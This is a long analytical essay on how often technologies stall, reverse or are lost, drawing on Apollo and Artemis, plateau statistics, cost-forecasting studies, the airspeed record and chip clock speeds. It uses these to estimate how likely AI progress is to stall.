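# How Often Technologies Stall or Regress, and What That Implies for AI

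## What it means for a technology to stall, reverse or be lost

Technological progress is improvement in what people can do with tools and machines and in how cheaply they can do it. Researchers usually track it with one measure, such as the speed of the fastest car or the price of a unit of electricity. Many such measures have improved for decades at a fairly steady pace. Some then stall, while others reverse as the technology gets worse or more expensive, and occasionally people forget how to make something altogether. These interruptions matter for forecasting artificial intelligence (AI) because most forecasts start from a trend in AI performance, and the forecaster has to decide how long the trend will last.

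A technology's *frontier* is the best measured performance that anyone has achieved by a given date. The technology has stalled, or is on a *plateau*, during any period of years in which its frontier improves little or not at all. For example, *Examples of Progress for a Particular Technology Stopping* (2023), a collection of long performance records by the research group AI Impacts, shows that the record for manned altitude, the farthest people have travelled from Earth, was set in 1970 and still stood 53 years later.

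A technology *reverses* when its performance or cost gets worse or its use declines, though people still know how to make it. After inflation, American utilities paid several times as much per kilowatt of capacity for nuclear plants finished in the 1980s as for those finished around 1970, though engineers knew how to build reactors throughout.

A *loss* is more serious, because nobody can make or do the thing any longer without reinventing it. This happened with Fogbank, a classified material in some US nuclear warheads. The weapons plants stopped making it, and when they needed more in the 2000s they had to work out the process again.

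A technology's performance can stop improving while its use grows. Airliners fly no faster than they did in the 1960s, but far more people fly in them. It therefore helps to ask separately whether the best performance has stopped rising, whether use has declined, and whether people can still do what they once could.

Whether a technology has stalled depends on the measure. Some of the series that AI Impacts collected are records, such as land speed, and others are averages, such as the fuel efficiency of farm tractors. A record depends on one attempt that somebody was willing to pay for, while an average depends on what thousands of buyers choose. The average can therefore keep rising for years after the record stops, as owners scrap their old machines. It can also flatten for reasons that have little to do with engineering. For instance, AI Impacts suggests that cheaper fuel might weaken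 the incentive to build efficient tractors.

### Crewed flight to the Moon, measured four ways

Crewed flight to the Moon shows how much the classification of a technology as stalled, reversed or lost can vary. The United States landed six crews there between 1969 and 1972 in the Apollo programme, stopped funding the flights, and is now trying to return through the Artemis programme.

Whether a performance plateau has ended can depend on how a plateau is defined. On 6 April 2026 the four astronauts of Artemis II, who flew round the Moon without landing, broke the record distance from Earth of 248,655 miles, set by the crew of Apollo 13 in 1970 (NASA 2026). They reached 252,756 miles, a gain of 1.6 per cent in 56 years, or about 0.03 per cent a year. The plateau ended in April 2026 if breaking the record is enough to end it, but it is arguably still running if a plateau is a period in which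 performance "barely improves".

The distance record is also a strange measure, because it reflects a flight path and the distance of the Moon more than the quality of the rocket. Scientific American's *NASA's Artemis II astronauts are officially farther from Earth than any human* recounts that Apollo 13's crew set it by accident, when an oxygen tank exploded about 205,000 miles out and NASA swung the capsule round the Moon to get them home quickly. The record for the longest stay on the lunar surface is different, because nobody has landed there since it was set. The Planetary Society's *Apollo 17* gives that record as 75 hours, in December 1972.

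The typical crewed spaceflight covered far less distance after 1972, even though the distance record held steady for decades. The only two crewed flights in 1972 both went to the Moon. Of the hundreds that followed, none before Artemis II took people more than about a thousand miles from the ground.

Dreier (2026), in *3 charts that show how Artemis compares to Apollo*, put American spending up to the first Apollo landing at about $290 billion in 2025 dollars, and projected roughly $105 billion for Artemis by a first landing in 2028, a little over a third as much. The comparison somewhat understates Artemis's cost, because Dreier counts spending only from 2017, when a presidential directive made the Moon the centre of US space policy. NASA had already been paying for the rocket and capsule for years by then.

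Reaching a first landing seems to have become much cheaper, but repeating it has not, or at least not clearly. The Planetary Society's *How much did the Apollo program cost?* puts the whole of Apollo at $309 billion, also in 2025 dollars. Subtracting Dreier's $290 billion leaves $19 billion for the five later landings, a little under $4 billion each. The Society's wider total of $338 billion, which adds the Gemini flights and the robotic probes, leaves nearly $10 billion each. Both figures are rough, and probably low, since NASA had already bought much of the hardware by the summer of 1969. For Artemis, the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of the Artemis Missions* (2021) projected that producing and operating one rocket and capsule would cost $4.1 billion per launch over the first four missions, not including a lander.

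Use is the simplest of the four. Twenty-four astronauts flew to the Moon between 1968 and 1972, and twelve of them walked on it, according to Ars Technica's *Artemis II broke Fred Haise's distance record* (2026). Nobody went again for more than 53 years, until Artemis II carried four people there. NASA now aims for one crewed landing a year, according to NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Management of Programs and Projects after Mission Termination* (2026). Apollo made six landings in under three and a half years, so even if NASA meets its goal, fewer people would visit the Moon each year than in 1971.

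The last of the four, the ability to do it at all, is the hardest to judge. The Saturn V, the rocket that carried the Apollo crews, last flew in 1973. For the next half century nobody had a rocket and capsule ready to take people to the Moon, and nobody can land people there today. NASA is aiming for a landing in 2028, after an extra test flight in low Earth orbit. CBS News' *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing* reports that in October 2026 the agency was waiting for test results before choosing between landers from SpaceX and Blue Origin.

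The Moon landing is mostly not a lost technology under the definition above. When Apollo began, some scientists feared that astronauts would sink into the lunar surface, and NASA launched 21 robotic missions in seven years, for about $12 billion, to find out what the ground was like. Nobody has to relearn what those missions found. Dreier also points out that Artemis can draw on facilities and a commercial space industry that did not exist in 1961.

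Apollo took eight years to get from President Kennedy's request to a landing, while Artemis will need at least eleven from the 2017 directive. If the knowledge had survived intact, one might expect the second attempt to go faster. Lower funding explains much of the delay, since Apollo's budget peaked at about $42 billion a year and Artemis has averaged about $6 billion, but it is hard to say whether it explains all of it. The science and records survived, but the factories, the tested hardware and most of the people who had done the work did not, and engineers are designing new landers instead of rebuilding the old one. Crewed lunar landing therefore falls between a reversal and a loss, closer to a reversal.

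So the same technology over the same half century counts as a plateau, a partial improvement, a collapse or a near-loss, depending on the measure. Any claim about how often technologies stall depends on a similar choice of measure.

### Curves, rates and classes

A forecaster also needs a picture of how progress ends. Growth is *exponential* when a quantity rises by the same percentage every year. An *S-curve*, or sigmoid, starts out like an exponential, passes an inflection point where growth is fastest in absolute terms, and then levels off at a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function:

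P = K / (1 + e^(−r(t − m)))

Here P is performance at time t, K is the ceiling, r is the early growth rate, and m is the date of the midpoint, when P equals half of K. Long before the midpoint, the S-curve is almost the same as the exponential K·e^(r(t − m)). It falls below the exponential by exactly the fraction of the ceiling it has reached. At 5 per cent of the ceiling it is 5 per cent below, too little to notice in noisy data, and at the midpoint it is 50 per cent below. Early data therefore contain very little information about where the ceiling is, or whether there is one.

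This is the root of a long quarrel between Ray Kurzweil and Theodore Modis, which *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) describes. Kurzweil is an inventor who predicts runaway technological growth, and Modis has spent much of his career fitting S-curves to data. Modis thinks Kurzweil has mistaken the middle of an S-curve for an exponential. Kurzweil agrees that each technology levels off, but replies that new ones take over, so the succession as a whole keeps accelerating. He thinks they disagree only about how long the levelling takes.

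Modis's own forecast shows how hard it is to find a ceiling in advance. In 2005 he fitted an S-curve to the spread of the internet and expected use to settle at around 72 per cent. By the time Fisher and Severini wrote, use in the United States was around 92 per cent and still climbing. Modis had offered his figure as notional, so the miss should not count too heavily against him. But this was an easy case, because use clearly could not exceed 100 per cent, and no such bound is known for most technologies, including AI.

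The alternative to fitting a curve is to count what happened to other technologies. A *base rate* is how often an outcome occurred in a set of comparable past cases, called the *reference class*. If 30 of the 100 trends in a reference class had stalled within ten years, the base rate would be 30 per cent. The hard part is deciding which cases are comparable. For a new rocket, the reference class might be earlier rockets, all vehicles, or every technology with a long enough record, and each choice can produce a different base rate.

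A *hazard rate* is the chance that a trend still running will end in a given year. AI Impacts' altitude series covers the 104 years from 1920 to 2023. Progress stopped in 1935 for 16 years and in 1970 for 53, leaving 35 years of progress. Two stops in 35 years of progress give a hazard rate of about 6 per cent a year. If that rate were constant, a little over half of the trends running today would still be running after ten years.

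Two stops are far too few for a reliable estimate, and AI Impacts identified them by looking at the graph, without a statistical test. Still, the example shows that a technology can be stalled in most years even when the chance of a stop in any given year of progress is small. Progress stood still in two-thirds of the years in the series. That share is useful for judging whether a technology is likely to be stalled at a random moment, but the yearly chance of a stop is the relevant number for a trend that is clearly still moving, as AI's was when most forecasters began extending it.

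### The question for AI

Comparing AI with rockets or reactors requires a rough idea of how developers make it. A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers called *weights*. Developers choose the network's design and the procedure for adjusting the weights, which together are the *algorithms*. They gather *data*, at first mostly text, and have the network repeatedly predict the next fragment. After each batch of predictions, the procedure shifts every weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error. Later training rewards the model for answers that people prefer or that pass a check, such as computer code that works. *Compute* is the amount of calculation all this takes, which developers buy as chips, electricity and time. Running the finished model also takes compute, though less per use. Training produces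 a file of weights, which anyone who holds it can copy exactly.

AI progress therefore has three inputs, compute, data and algorithms, all of which cost money. The four measures from the Moon example also apply to AI: the best score any model achieves, the price of a given level of performance, the number of people using AI, and the ability to train and run models at all. The best score could stall while prices fell rapidly and the number of users grew rapidly.

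A forecaster who extends AI's trend for another ten years assumes that it will not stall in that time. This amounts to a hazard rate of zero, which few would defend if asked directly. A forecaster who expects a stall needs to give a rate, because "all trends end" applies to every trend and gives no date. They also need to identify a cause that can affect AI in particular, through one of its inputs or the funding for those inputs.

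Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear. Policymakers Should Be Prepared*, suggested that progress might plateau if investors cut their spending because profits did not arrive, or if the prevailing technical approach proved unsuited to tasks that demand more independent action. He expected any such plateau to be temporary, because computing would keep getting cheaper and eventually make the work attractive again. If he is right, a forecast of a stall should also include how long it will last. A three-year pause would barely change a forecast for the middle of the century, but a pause of 56 years, like the gap between Apollo 13 and Artemis II, would overturn it.

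Fisher and Severini argue that science cannot prove whether innovation will keep accelerating, grow steadily or stagnate, and that people on both sides rely on beliefs about history instead. That seems right over centuries, but over ten or twenty years the past behaviour of other technologies gives forecasters at least a starting number, and they can be asked for a reason if they depart from it.

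## How often measured progress stops

AI Impacts looked by eye for interruptions in eleven long performance series, including the record distance of people from Earth. It counted 23 periods of progress, which lasted 5 to 78 years and averaged 20, and 18 plateaus, which lasted 5 to 53 years and averaged 21.

| Measure | Years covered | Plateaus: starting year and length |
|---|---|---|
| Fuel efficiency, average farm tractor | 1920–1970 | 1940 (30 years) |
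| Pulling force, average locomotive | 1904–1967 | 1955 (10) |
| Efficiency, average steam power plant | 1920–1970 | 1933 (5), 1943 (5), 1960 (10) |
| Record altitude reached by people | 1920–2023 | 1935 (16), 1970 (53) |
| Record land speed | 1898–1997 | 1909 (12), 1939 (24), 1970 (27) |
| Tallest structure | 1950–2020 | 1963 (46) |
| Highest temperature of a superconductor | 1910–2020 | 1988 (27) |
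| Highest energy of a particle accelerator | 1930–2010 | 1935 (5), 1960 (20) |
| Most intense artificial light | 1936–2010 | 1943 (17), 1976 (19) |
| Optical fibre, capacity times distance | 1975–2000 | 1985 (5) |
| Longest bridge span | 1900–2020 | 1937 (45) |

How often progress stops varies widely between technologies. The highest known temperature for superconductivity, the conduction of electricity without resistance, rose for 78 years before its only plateau, while the efficiency of steam plants stopped improving three times in 50 years. Fast progress can also stop. Lasers raised the record for light intensity ten-billion-fold in 16 years, but the record then stayed the same for 19 years.

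### From a count to a yearly rate

The 23 periods of progress lasted 20 years on average, or about 460 years in total. Progress stopped 18 times in those years. There are fewer stops than periods because several measures were still improving when their series ended. Dividing 18 by 460 gives a hazard rate of 3.9 per cent a year.

If the hazard rate h stays constant, the chance that a trend running today will stop within t years is

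1 − e^(−ht)

The term e^(−ht) is the chance that the trend lasts at least t years. With h at 0.039, the chance of a stop is about 18 per cent within five years and 32 per cent within ten. It reaches 50 per cent after about 18 years.

The 18 plateaus lasted 376 years in total, about 45 per cent of all the years observed. Fifteen of them ended before the data did. That is about 4 per cent for each year of plateau, almost exactly the rate at which ongoing trends stopped. At that rate, a measure that has just stalled has about an even chance of still being stalled 17 years later.

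The estimate rests on only eighteen events. If the stops were independent, chance alone would mean that the true hazard rate could be anywhere from about 2.3 to 6.2 per cent a year, and the chance of a stop within ten years from 21 to 46 per cent.

### How far the rate moves under different assumptions

A more serious worry is how the eleven series were selected. AI Impacts took three from Devendra Sahal's 1981 book *Patterns of Technological Innovation* and the rest from its own study of sudden jumps in performance, and published them as examples of progress stopping. Every one has at least one plateau or slowdown. The table would leave out a technology that had improved without a break for a century, and this selection pushes the hazard rate up.

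If a series had to stop once to get onto the list, the years after that first stop are fairer evidence, because nothing required a second. After their first plateaus, the eleven series had 208 further years of progress and seven further stops, or 3.4 per cent a year, only slightly below the original figure. This correction is rough because it works fully only if all technologies share the same hazard rate, and they may not. If some technologies almost never stall, the list leaves them out, and reanalysing it can't correct for their absence.

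Eight of the 18 stops began between 1933 and 1943. Nine of the series were running in that decade, and seven of them stopped, one of them twice. Progress stopped at a rate of about 14 per cent a year in that decade, compared with 2.4 per cent in all other years (ten stops in 412 years of progress). The rate was therefore about six times higher during the decade of the Depression and the Second World War, although picking the decade after seeing the dates exaggerates the contrast somewhat. AI Impacts notes that the war moved research money and effort to other things. So the stops were not independent, and the range of 2.3 to 6.2 per cent above is too narrow. Forecasting with the average rate also assumes the usual mixture of quiet and very bad decades.

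The rate depends on what counts as a stop. In the two accelerator entries, progress slowed a great deal but didn't stop, so a stricter count would leave them out. Every plateau on the list lasted at least five years, so the rate doesn't cover shorter pauses, and four of the 18 lasted exactly five. Someone planning for 2050 may care only about stops of ten years or more. The table below shows how each choice changes the rate. It uses 468 years of progress, the sum of the gaps between the dated plateaus, which is close enough to the 460 above.

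| Which stops count | Stops | Years of progress | Hazard per year | Chance of a stop within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 18 | 18 | 468 | 3.8% | 32% |
| Without the accelerator slowdowns | 16 | 493 | 3.2% | 28% |
| Only plateaus of ten years or more | 14 | 488 | 2.9% | 25% |
| Only after each series' first plateau | 7 | 208 | 3.4% | 29% |
| Only outside 1933–1943 | 10 | 412 | 2.4% | 22% |

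All of these adjustments lower the rate, and none of them lowers it by even half.

Eight of the series are records and three are averages. The averages stopped slightly more often than the records, even though an average can keep rising after a record stops. They stopped five times in 103 years of progress, against 13 times in 365 for the records, but with only five stops the difference could easily be chance. Plateaus in the records were about twice as long, at 24 years against 12. Part of that gap arises because the tractor and steam-plant series, both averages, end in 1970 in the middle of a plateau of unknown length. The altitude series also ends in mid-plateau, so the overall average plateau length of 21 years is too low. Dividing the 376 total plateau years by the 15 plateaus that did end gives 25.

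A record can also stand for decades because one project far overshot the trend. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress in history* gives the example of the Great Eastern, a steamship that Isambard Kingdom Brunel built in the 1850s. By many measures, it apparently took forty years for anyone to build a larger ship. Shipyards could have launched bigger ordinary ships every year in between, and the record would still have shown a plateau.

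### Forecasting costs instead of counting stops

Another way to test how far trends can be trusted is to forecast with them and measure the errors. Farmer and Lafond did this for the unit costs of 53 technologies in *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015). These include transistors, solar modules, milk and Japanese beer, but nearly three-quarters are industrial chemicals and metals.

They treated the cost of each technology as a *random walk with drift*. Let y be the logarithm of the cost. Each year it changes by a fixed amount μ, the drift, plus a random shock n:

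y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

For a technology that is getting cheaper, μ is negative. Shocks have permanent effects in this model. If a shortage raises the price of solar modules one year, the forecast price falls at the usual rate from its new, higher level instead of returning to the old trend line.

Farmer and Lafond forecast costs by taking the average yearly change over the last m years and extending it from the latest cost. For each past year, they used only the six most recent costs at that point (five yearly changes, so m = 5) to forecast every later year for which they had data, up to 20 years ahead. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with actual costs.

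The theory predicts how large the errors should be. If K is the typical size of a yearly shock, estimated from the same few years of data, then the average squared error of a forecast τ years ahead, measured in units of K², is

(m − 1)/(m − 3) × (τ + τ²/m)

The τ in the bracket comes from yearly shocks accumulating, and would be there even if the forecaster knew the drift exactly. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated drift, which causes a forecast error that grows in proportion to the horizon, so its square grows with the square of the horizon. More years of data shrink this part. The fraction in front corrects for having to estimate K as well. With m = 5, the formula gives 2.4 for one year ahead and 60 for ten. The square roots give a typical error of about 1.5 yearly shocks after one year and nearly 8 after ten.

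Dividing by K puts volatile and steady technologies on the same scale, so the errors of all 53 can be pooled. The pooled errors grew with the horizon as the formula predicts, but their squares were about twice the predicted size. Farmer and Lafond dealt with this by letting 0.63 of each year's shock carry over into the next year. The model then fits well at nearly every horizon, but they chose 0.63 because it fits. Estimates made one technology at a time average only about 0.25, and the model fails the statistical test at that value. The growth in errors is therefore a real finding, but the model matches their size partly because it was adjusted after the fact.

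In 2013 a solar module cost $0.82 per watt of capacity, and the price had been falling by about 10 per cent a year since 1980. Farmer and Lafond gave a probability of roughly 5 per cent that modules would cost as much or more in 2030. At a drift of −0.10 a year, the log of the price falls by 1.7 over those 17 years, which takes the price down to about $0.15. With 33 years of data, yearly shocks of 0.15 and part of each shock carrying over into the next year, the standard deviation of the forecast is about 1.03. A price no lower than in 2013 would miss the forecast by 1.7, or 1.65 standard deviations, and a normal distribution puts about 5 per cent of its weight beyond that point. Without the carry-over the probability would be between 1 and 2 per cent, so the adjustment matters a good deal for forecasting stalls.

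At long horizons, costs fell slightly more slowly than the trend-based forecasts implied. Up to 11 years ahead, the difference is small enough to be chance. Beyond that, there is evidence of a real bias, though fewer technologies have data series long enough to test it. Occasional permanent slowdowns would produce a bias like this, but so would other things.

Costs may fall because of accumulated production rather than the passage of time. Engineers have known since the 1930s that the cost of many products falls by a constant proportion each time the total number ever made doubles, a pattern they call the experience curve. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (Lafond, Bailey and colleagues, 2017) tested forecasts based on cumulative production for 51 products and found them about as accurate as forecasts based on time. The results are similar because cumulative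 production usually grows at a steady percentage rate, so either one can be estimated closely from the other. The two forecasts would diverge if production stopped growing. If experience lowers costs, then a cost trend depends on people continuing to buy more of the product, and it can slow when demand weakens, even if the technology is not near a technical limit.

### Why trends can be forecast on average while single measures stop

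The chance that progress in a measure will stop within ten years is roughly one in three, while the chance that solar modules will be no cheaper after 17 years is one in twenty. Much of the difference arises because the two estimates are for different questions, so they are less contradictory than they look.

AI Impacts counted whether progress stopped at any time during the period, whereas Farmer and Lafond compared only the end with the beginning. If a trend runs for eight years and then goes flat, AI Impacts would count a stop by the tenth year, but Farmer and Lafond would count an improvement. As the horizon gets longer, the chance that progress has stopped at some point can only go up, but the chance that a technology ends no better than it began can fall. Putting shorter horizons into the solar calculation gives a chance of about 14 per cent that modules would be no cheaper after five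 years, 8 per cent after ten and 5 per cent after 17, because the steady fall in price accumulates faster than the noise.

A technology can be forecastable and still have a wide range of likely outcomes. The solar forecast for 2030 ranges from about 2 cents to about $1.18 per watt within two standard deviations, roughly a sixtyfold difference. The tests showed that error bars of this kind are about the right width, and a plateau of several years fits well within them.

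The samples are also biased in opposite directions. The eleven series all had an interruption, whereas Farmer and Lafond began with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity. They chose which to remove using each technology's complete record. A forecaster in an earlier year would not have had that record and could have relied on a trend that was about to fail. The test may therefore omit some of the worst failures, which would make trends look more dependable than they were at the time. The size of this effect is hard to judge because most of the series are only 15 or 20 years long.

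How often measured progress stops also depends on the choice of measure. A factory can make the same chemical more cheaply every year through many small savings that require no new ideas about the chemical. By contrast, a speed or height record improves only when someone tries to beat it and succeeds.

In *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation*, Sood, James and colleagues (2012) tracked the best product on sale in each of 25 technologies, covering lighting, printers, monitors, computer memory, data transfer and car batteries. The data spanned 804 technology-years. For each technology, they held back the last five years, fitted several models to the rest, and compared the predictions with what had happened. The models included an exponential, as in Moore's law (the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years), three kinds of S-curve, and a forecast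 of no change.

The lazy forecast had a median error of 0.24 on a log scale, lower than any of the smooth curves. The S-curves had errors of 0.27 to 0.31, and the exponential had an error of 0.45. None of the curves got below 0.24, even with extra information such as the number of rival technologies in the market. The researchers' own model, Step And Wait, had an error of 0.20, or 0.13 with the extra information. It assumes that performance stays constant for a while, jumps, and then stays constant again, and it estimates the usual size of the jump and length of the wait for each technology.

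The model's average wait between improvements was 1.25 years for magnetic storage and nearly 20 years for incandescent bulbs. For 12 of the 25 technologies it was five years or longer. By the standard of the AI Impacts list, an ordinary wait between two improvements in light bulbs would count as a stall. Five years without progress would have been four times the average wait for magnetic storage but only about a quarter of the average for incandescent bulbs, which suggests that a few flat years are much more unusual for some technologies than for others.

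I would not put too much weight on the simple forecast's better result, because five years is a short test and most of the held-out data came from 2005 to 2009, which includes a financial crisis.

Over a longer period, a forecast of "no change" will be less accurate than almost any upward curve for a technology that improves at all. Sood and colleagues also found that newer technologies improved in larger steps, with shorter waits between them, than older ones. Most of the series on the AI Impacts list begin before 1940, so their hazard rate may be somewhat too high for a technology that started recently.

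Whether progress appears to stop also depends on how narrowly the technology is defined. Crawford (2020), who writes about the history of progress, agrees with Kurzweil that every technology levels off, provided it is "defined narrowly enough". In the optical-fibre series, each generation of cable levelled off, and one changeover took long enough to show up as a five-year plateau, but the capacity of fibre as a whole kept rising for decades.

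### What follows a pause

When progress restarts, it may resume at its old rate, or it may run faster for a while and catch up to its old trend. Without any catching up, a 20-year plateau leaves the technology permanently 20 years behind that trend.

AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* looked for technologies that caught up after being held back. An *overhang* is the gap that could build up if an outside obstacle, such as a war or a ban, slowed or stopped a technology's progress while its main inputs kept improving. Once the obstacle was gone, developers could use all the improved inputs at once. The search covered several hundred graphs from 21 case studies and the database that supplied most of Farmer and Lafond's cost data.

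The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped abruptly in 1939, and although drivers set new records from 1947, there was no significant progress until 1963. Engineers had developed the jet engine for aircraft during the war, but private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 a jet-powered car took the record for the first time, and speeds then rose extremely fast for two years.

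Even so, the land speed record did not quite return to the trend line that AI Impacts had fitted to the years from 1920 to 1940, and by 1970 it had stalled again, this time for 27 years. After the earlier plateau, from 1909 to 1921, progress resumed at about its previous rate, with no catching up. Land speed is also a poor guide to commercially important technologies. Even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars, and somebody might have put a jet engine in a car sooner if more money had been at stake.

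Optical fibre capacity did recover fully from its plateau of 1985 to 1990, rising quickly to the old trend line and staying on it for at least another decade. But the delay in this case came from the technology itself. Most new generations of cable had needed one major change, and this one needed three at the same time, so it arrived late and brought a bigger improvement. Progress in particle accelerators also sped up after slow periods, when physicists found new designs to replace those that had reached their limits.

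Cases like these were rare, and AI Impacts concluded that catching up after a pause is "at least uncommon". In many of the graphs, progress after a pause was no faster than before. When performance did leap, progress beforehand had more often been accelerating than stalled. One researcher did the search by reading graphs, and many of the series had no clear trend to return to, so the search may have missed some recoveries.

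In a forecast, progress missed during a stall is usually not recovered. A measure that improves by 10 per cent a year and then stops for 21 years, the average on the AI Impacts list, ends up at about a seventh of the level its old trend would have reached. If it resumes improving at 10 per cent a year, it stays at that fraction of the old trend. To catch up in another 21 years, it would have to improve by about 21 per cent a year.

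## Technical limits and the replacement of one design by another

Engineers mostly improve a technology by refining a design that already works, and eventually the refinements run out. Devendra Sahal, whose 1981 book supplied three of the series on the AI Impacts list, called such a design a *technological guidepost*. Its few essential features stay the same while engineers make many small improvements to the rest. AI Impacts suggests this may cause some plateaus, with progress stopping when engineers have built the best possible version of a design and restarting when someone introduces a new one. Clark (1985), in *Interaction of design hierarchies*, described a similar pattern in manufacturing. Firms try many approaches at first, but once one dominates, later innovations tend to change only a small part of the product.

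The best possible version of a design often falls well short of what physics allows. A heat engine can turn at most a fraction 1 − T_c/T_h of its heat into work, where T_h and T_c are the temperatures of its hot and cold ends, measured from absolute zero. For a power plant with steam at 540°C and cooling water at 30°C, the limit is 63 per cent. The best steam plants of the 1960s reached about 40 per cent. Hotter steam would have helped, but it corroded the boiler tubes, and the alloys that could withstand it cost too much. The next large gain came from a different design, which burns gas in a turbine and uses the exhaust to make steam for a second turbine. The best plants of this kind now exceed 60 per cent.

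### Propellers, jets and the airspeed record

Pilots of propeller aircraft raised the official airspeed record from 275 km/h in February 1920 to 755 km/h in April 1939, a little over 5 per cent a year. By then propellers were close to their limit. Blade tips move faster than the aircraft because they spin as well as travel forward, and near the speed of sound they create shock waves that waste the engine's power. Enthusiasts have since rebuilt wartime fighters for speed, and in 2017 one of these aircraft reached 855 km/h in level flight, a gain of 13 per cent over the 1939 record in 78 years.

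The turbojet avoids the problem because it has no propeller. Spinning blades inside the engine compress the incoming air, fuel burns in it, and the exhaust pushes the aircraft forward. Frank Whittle patented one in Britain in 1930, and Hans von Ohain's engine first flew in Germany in August 1939, four months after the last propeller record. So the new design was in development long before the old one reached its limit, and wartime governments then funded it. A British jet took the official record in 1945 at 976 km/h. By 1965 the Americans had raised it to 3,331 km/h, an average gain of about 6.5 per cent a year.

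At such speeds the main obstacle is heat. An engine has to slow the oncoming air before it can use it, and the slowed air heats up to a temperature of

T_0 = T(1 + 0.2M²)

where T is the temperature of the air outside, again measured from absolute zero, and M is the Mach number, the aircraft's speed as a multiple of the speed of sound. High in the atmosphere, where it is about −56°C, the air reaches about 420°C at Mach 3.3 and over 1,000°C at Mach 5. A turbojet's compressor has to survive that before any fuel has burned.

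A *ramjet* has no compressor, because the aircraft's speed squeezes the air, but it can't start from rest. The engines of the SR-71, an American spy plane, combined the ramjet with the turbojet, which has a compressor. At high speed, much of the air skipped the later part of the compressor and went straight to the rear of the engine. An SR-71 set a speed record for crewed jets of 3,530 km/h on 28 July 1976, only 6 per cent faster than the 1965 record. Nobody has beaten the 1976 record in the 50 years since.

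Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* describes the airspeed record as three or four generations of technology, the last of which reached its limit at about 3,500 km/h, with too little economic or regulatory will to develop anything better. The lack of will seems to be the stronger explanation, because the limit applied to only one family of aircraft and people had already flown faster by other means. The X-15, a rocket plane launched from a bomber, reached 7,274 km/h with a pilot on board in 1967. In 2004 NASA's uncrewed X-43A reached 10,870 km/h using a *scramjet*, an engine that burns fuel in air still moving faster than sound.

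There was no buyer for a crewed aircraft that could routinely fly this fast. Even Concorde, the supersonic airliner, flew at only about 2,000 km/h. The US Air Force retired the SR-71 in the 1990s, so the speed of the fastest jet in service also fell.

Work on very fast flight has picked up again, but with uncrewed aircraft and mostly for military customers. *Double digits! Air-launched 'Talon A' hypersonic vehicle notches big flight milestone* (Wall, 2026) reports that Stratolaunch has flown its Talon-A, which drops from a larger aircraft and can reach Mach 5, more than ten times. Hermeus, a startup that wants to build reusable jets for such speeds, is further behind. *High-Speed Aircraft Startup Hermeus Joins Forces With Northrop Grumman* (Trevithick, 2026) reports that the company's drone first broke the sound barrier in May 2026 and that the next version is meant to pass Mach 2.

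The old trend could not have lasted much longer in any case. If the record had kept rising at its 1945–1965 rate, it would have reached about 28,000 km/h around 1999. That is the speed of a satellite in low orbit, which doesn't need lift from wings.

### Why computer chips stopped getting faster clocks

A computer chip contains many transistors, tiny switches that turn on and off in time with a clock. For decades manufacturers made the transistors smaller and the clock faster at the same time. Intel's leading processor ran at 16 million cycles a second in 1985 and 3.8 billion in 2004, a rise of about a third every year. Then clock speeds almost stopped rising. In 2024 Intel sold a desktop chip that could briefly reach 6.2 billion cycles a second, a rise of about 2.5 per cent a year since 2004.

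Power explains the change. The power that a switching transistor consumes is roughly

P = C × V² × f

where C is its capacitance (how much charge it takes to switch it at a given voltage), V is the voltage and f is the clock speed. In 1974 Robert Dennard and his colleagues worked out what happens when engineers shrink every dimension of a transistor and lower the voltage in the same proportion. Each transistor then uses less power, by exactly enough to make up for the larger number that fit in the same area. The chip gets faster and runs no hotter. This is *Dennard scaling*.

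It depended on the voltage continuing to fall. A transistor needs a certain minimum voltage to turn on, and as engineers lower that threshold, more current leaks through when the transistor is supposed to be off. Lowering the threshold by a tenth of a volt increases the leakage roughly tenfold. By the mid-2000s the leakage was so large that designers could no longer cut the voltage much. The table shows the formula's results when every dimension shrinks to 0.7 of its previous size, which doubles the number of transistors in a given area.

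| Change in one generation | Voltage falls too | Voltage fixed, clock still rises | Voltage and clock both fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capacitance | × 0.7 | × 0.7 | × 0.7 |
| Voltage | × 0.7 | × 1 | × 1 |
| Clock speed | × 1.4 | × 1.4 | × 1 |
| Power per transistor | × 0.5 | × 1 | × 0.7 |
| Power per unit of area | × 1 | × 2 | × 1.4 |

With a fixed voltage and a rising clock speed, heat per unit of area would have doubled every chip generation. Even at a constant clock speed it rises by 40 per cent a generation, so designers also had to leave parts of the chip switched off at any given moment.

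Transistors kept shrinking, though, and manufacturers used the extra ones to put several processors, or *cores*, on one chip. Within limits, a slower core can also run at a lower voltage, so the power it uses falls with roughly the cube of its speed. Two cores at 80 per cent of full speed together use about 1.02 times the power of one core at full speed (2 × 0.8³) and can do up to 1.6 times the work.

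Adding cores speeds up only work that can be split up. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, no number of cores can make it more than ten times faster. Word processors and many older programs therefore gained little, while graphics and neural networks gained a great deal. Training a neural network consists largely of multiplying big tables of numbers, which thousands of simple cores can share. AI faces other limits on compute and data, but it was held back little when clock speeds stopped rising.

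### When each step takes more research

Progress can also become harder to sustain when no ceiling is in sight, because each further step takes more work. Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, measured this with a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" (Bloom et al., 2020) estimates the number of researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of a skilled worker, so money spent on equipment counts as the people it could have hired. For chips, it assumes transistor numbers grew a steady 35 per cent a year, equivalent to doubling every two years. Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014 while growth stayed the same, so research productivity fell 18-fold, or 6.8 per cent a year, halving about every ten years. The figure depends on whose research counts, and the paper's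 other industry-wide estimates run from 8-fold to 26-fold.

Research productivity has also fallen in fields well beyond chips. Bloom and colleagues found that it fell by about 5 per cent a year for crop yields, and at a similar rate for progress against cancer and heart disease. It fell at more than 85 per cent of the American firms they sampled. For the US economy as a whole, research effort has risen 23-fold since the 1930s while productivity growth has slowed, which implies a 41-fold fall in research productivity.

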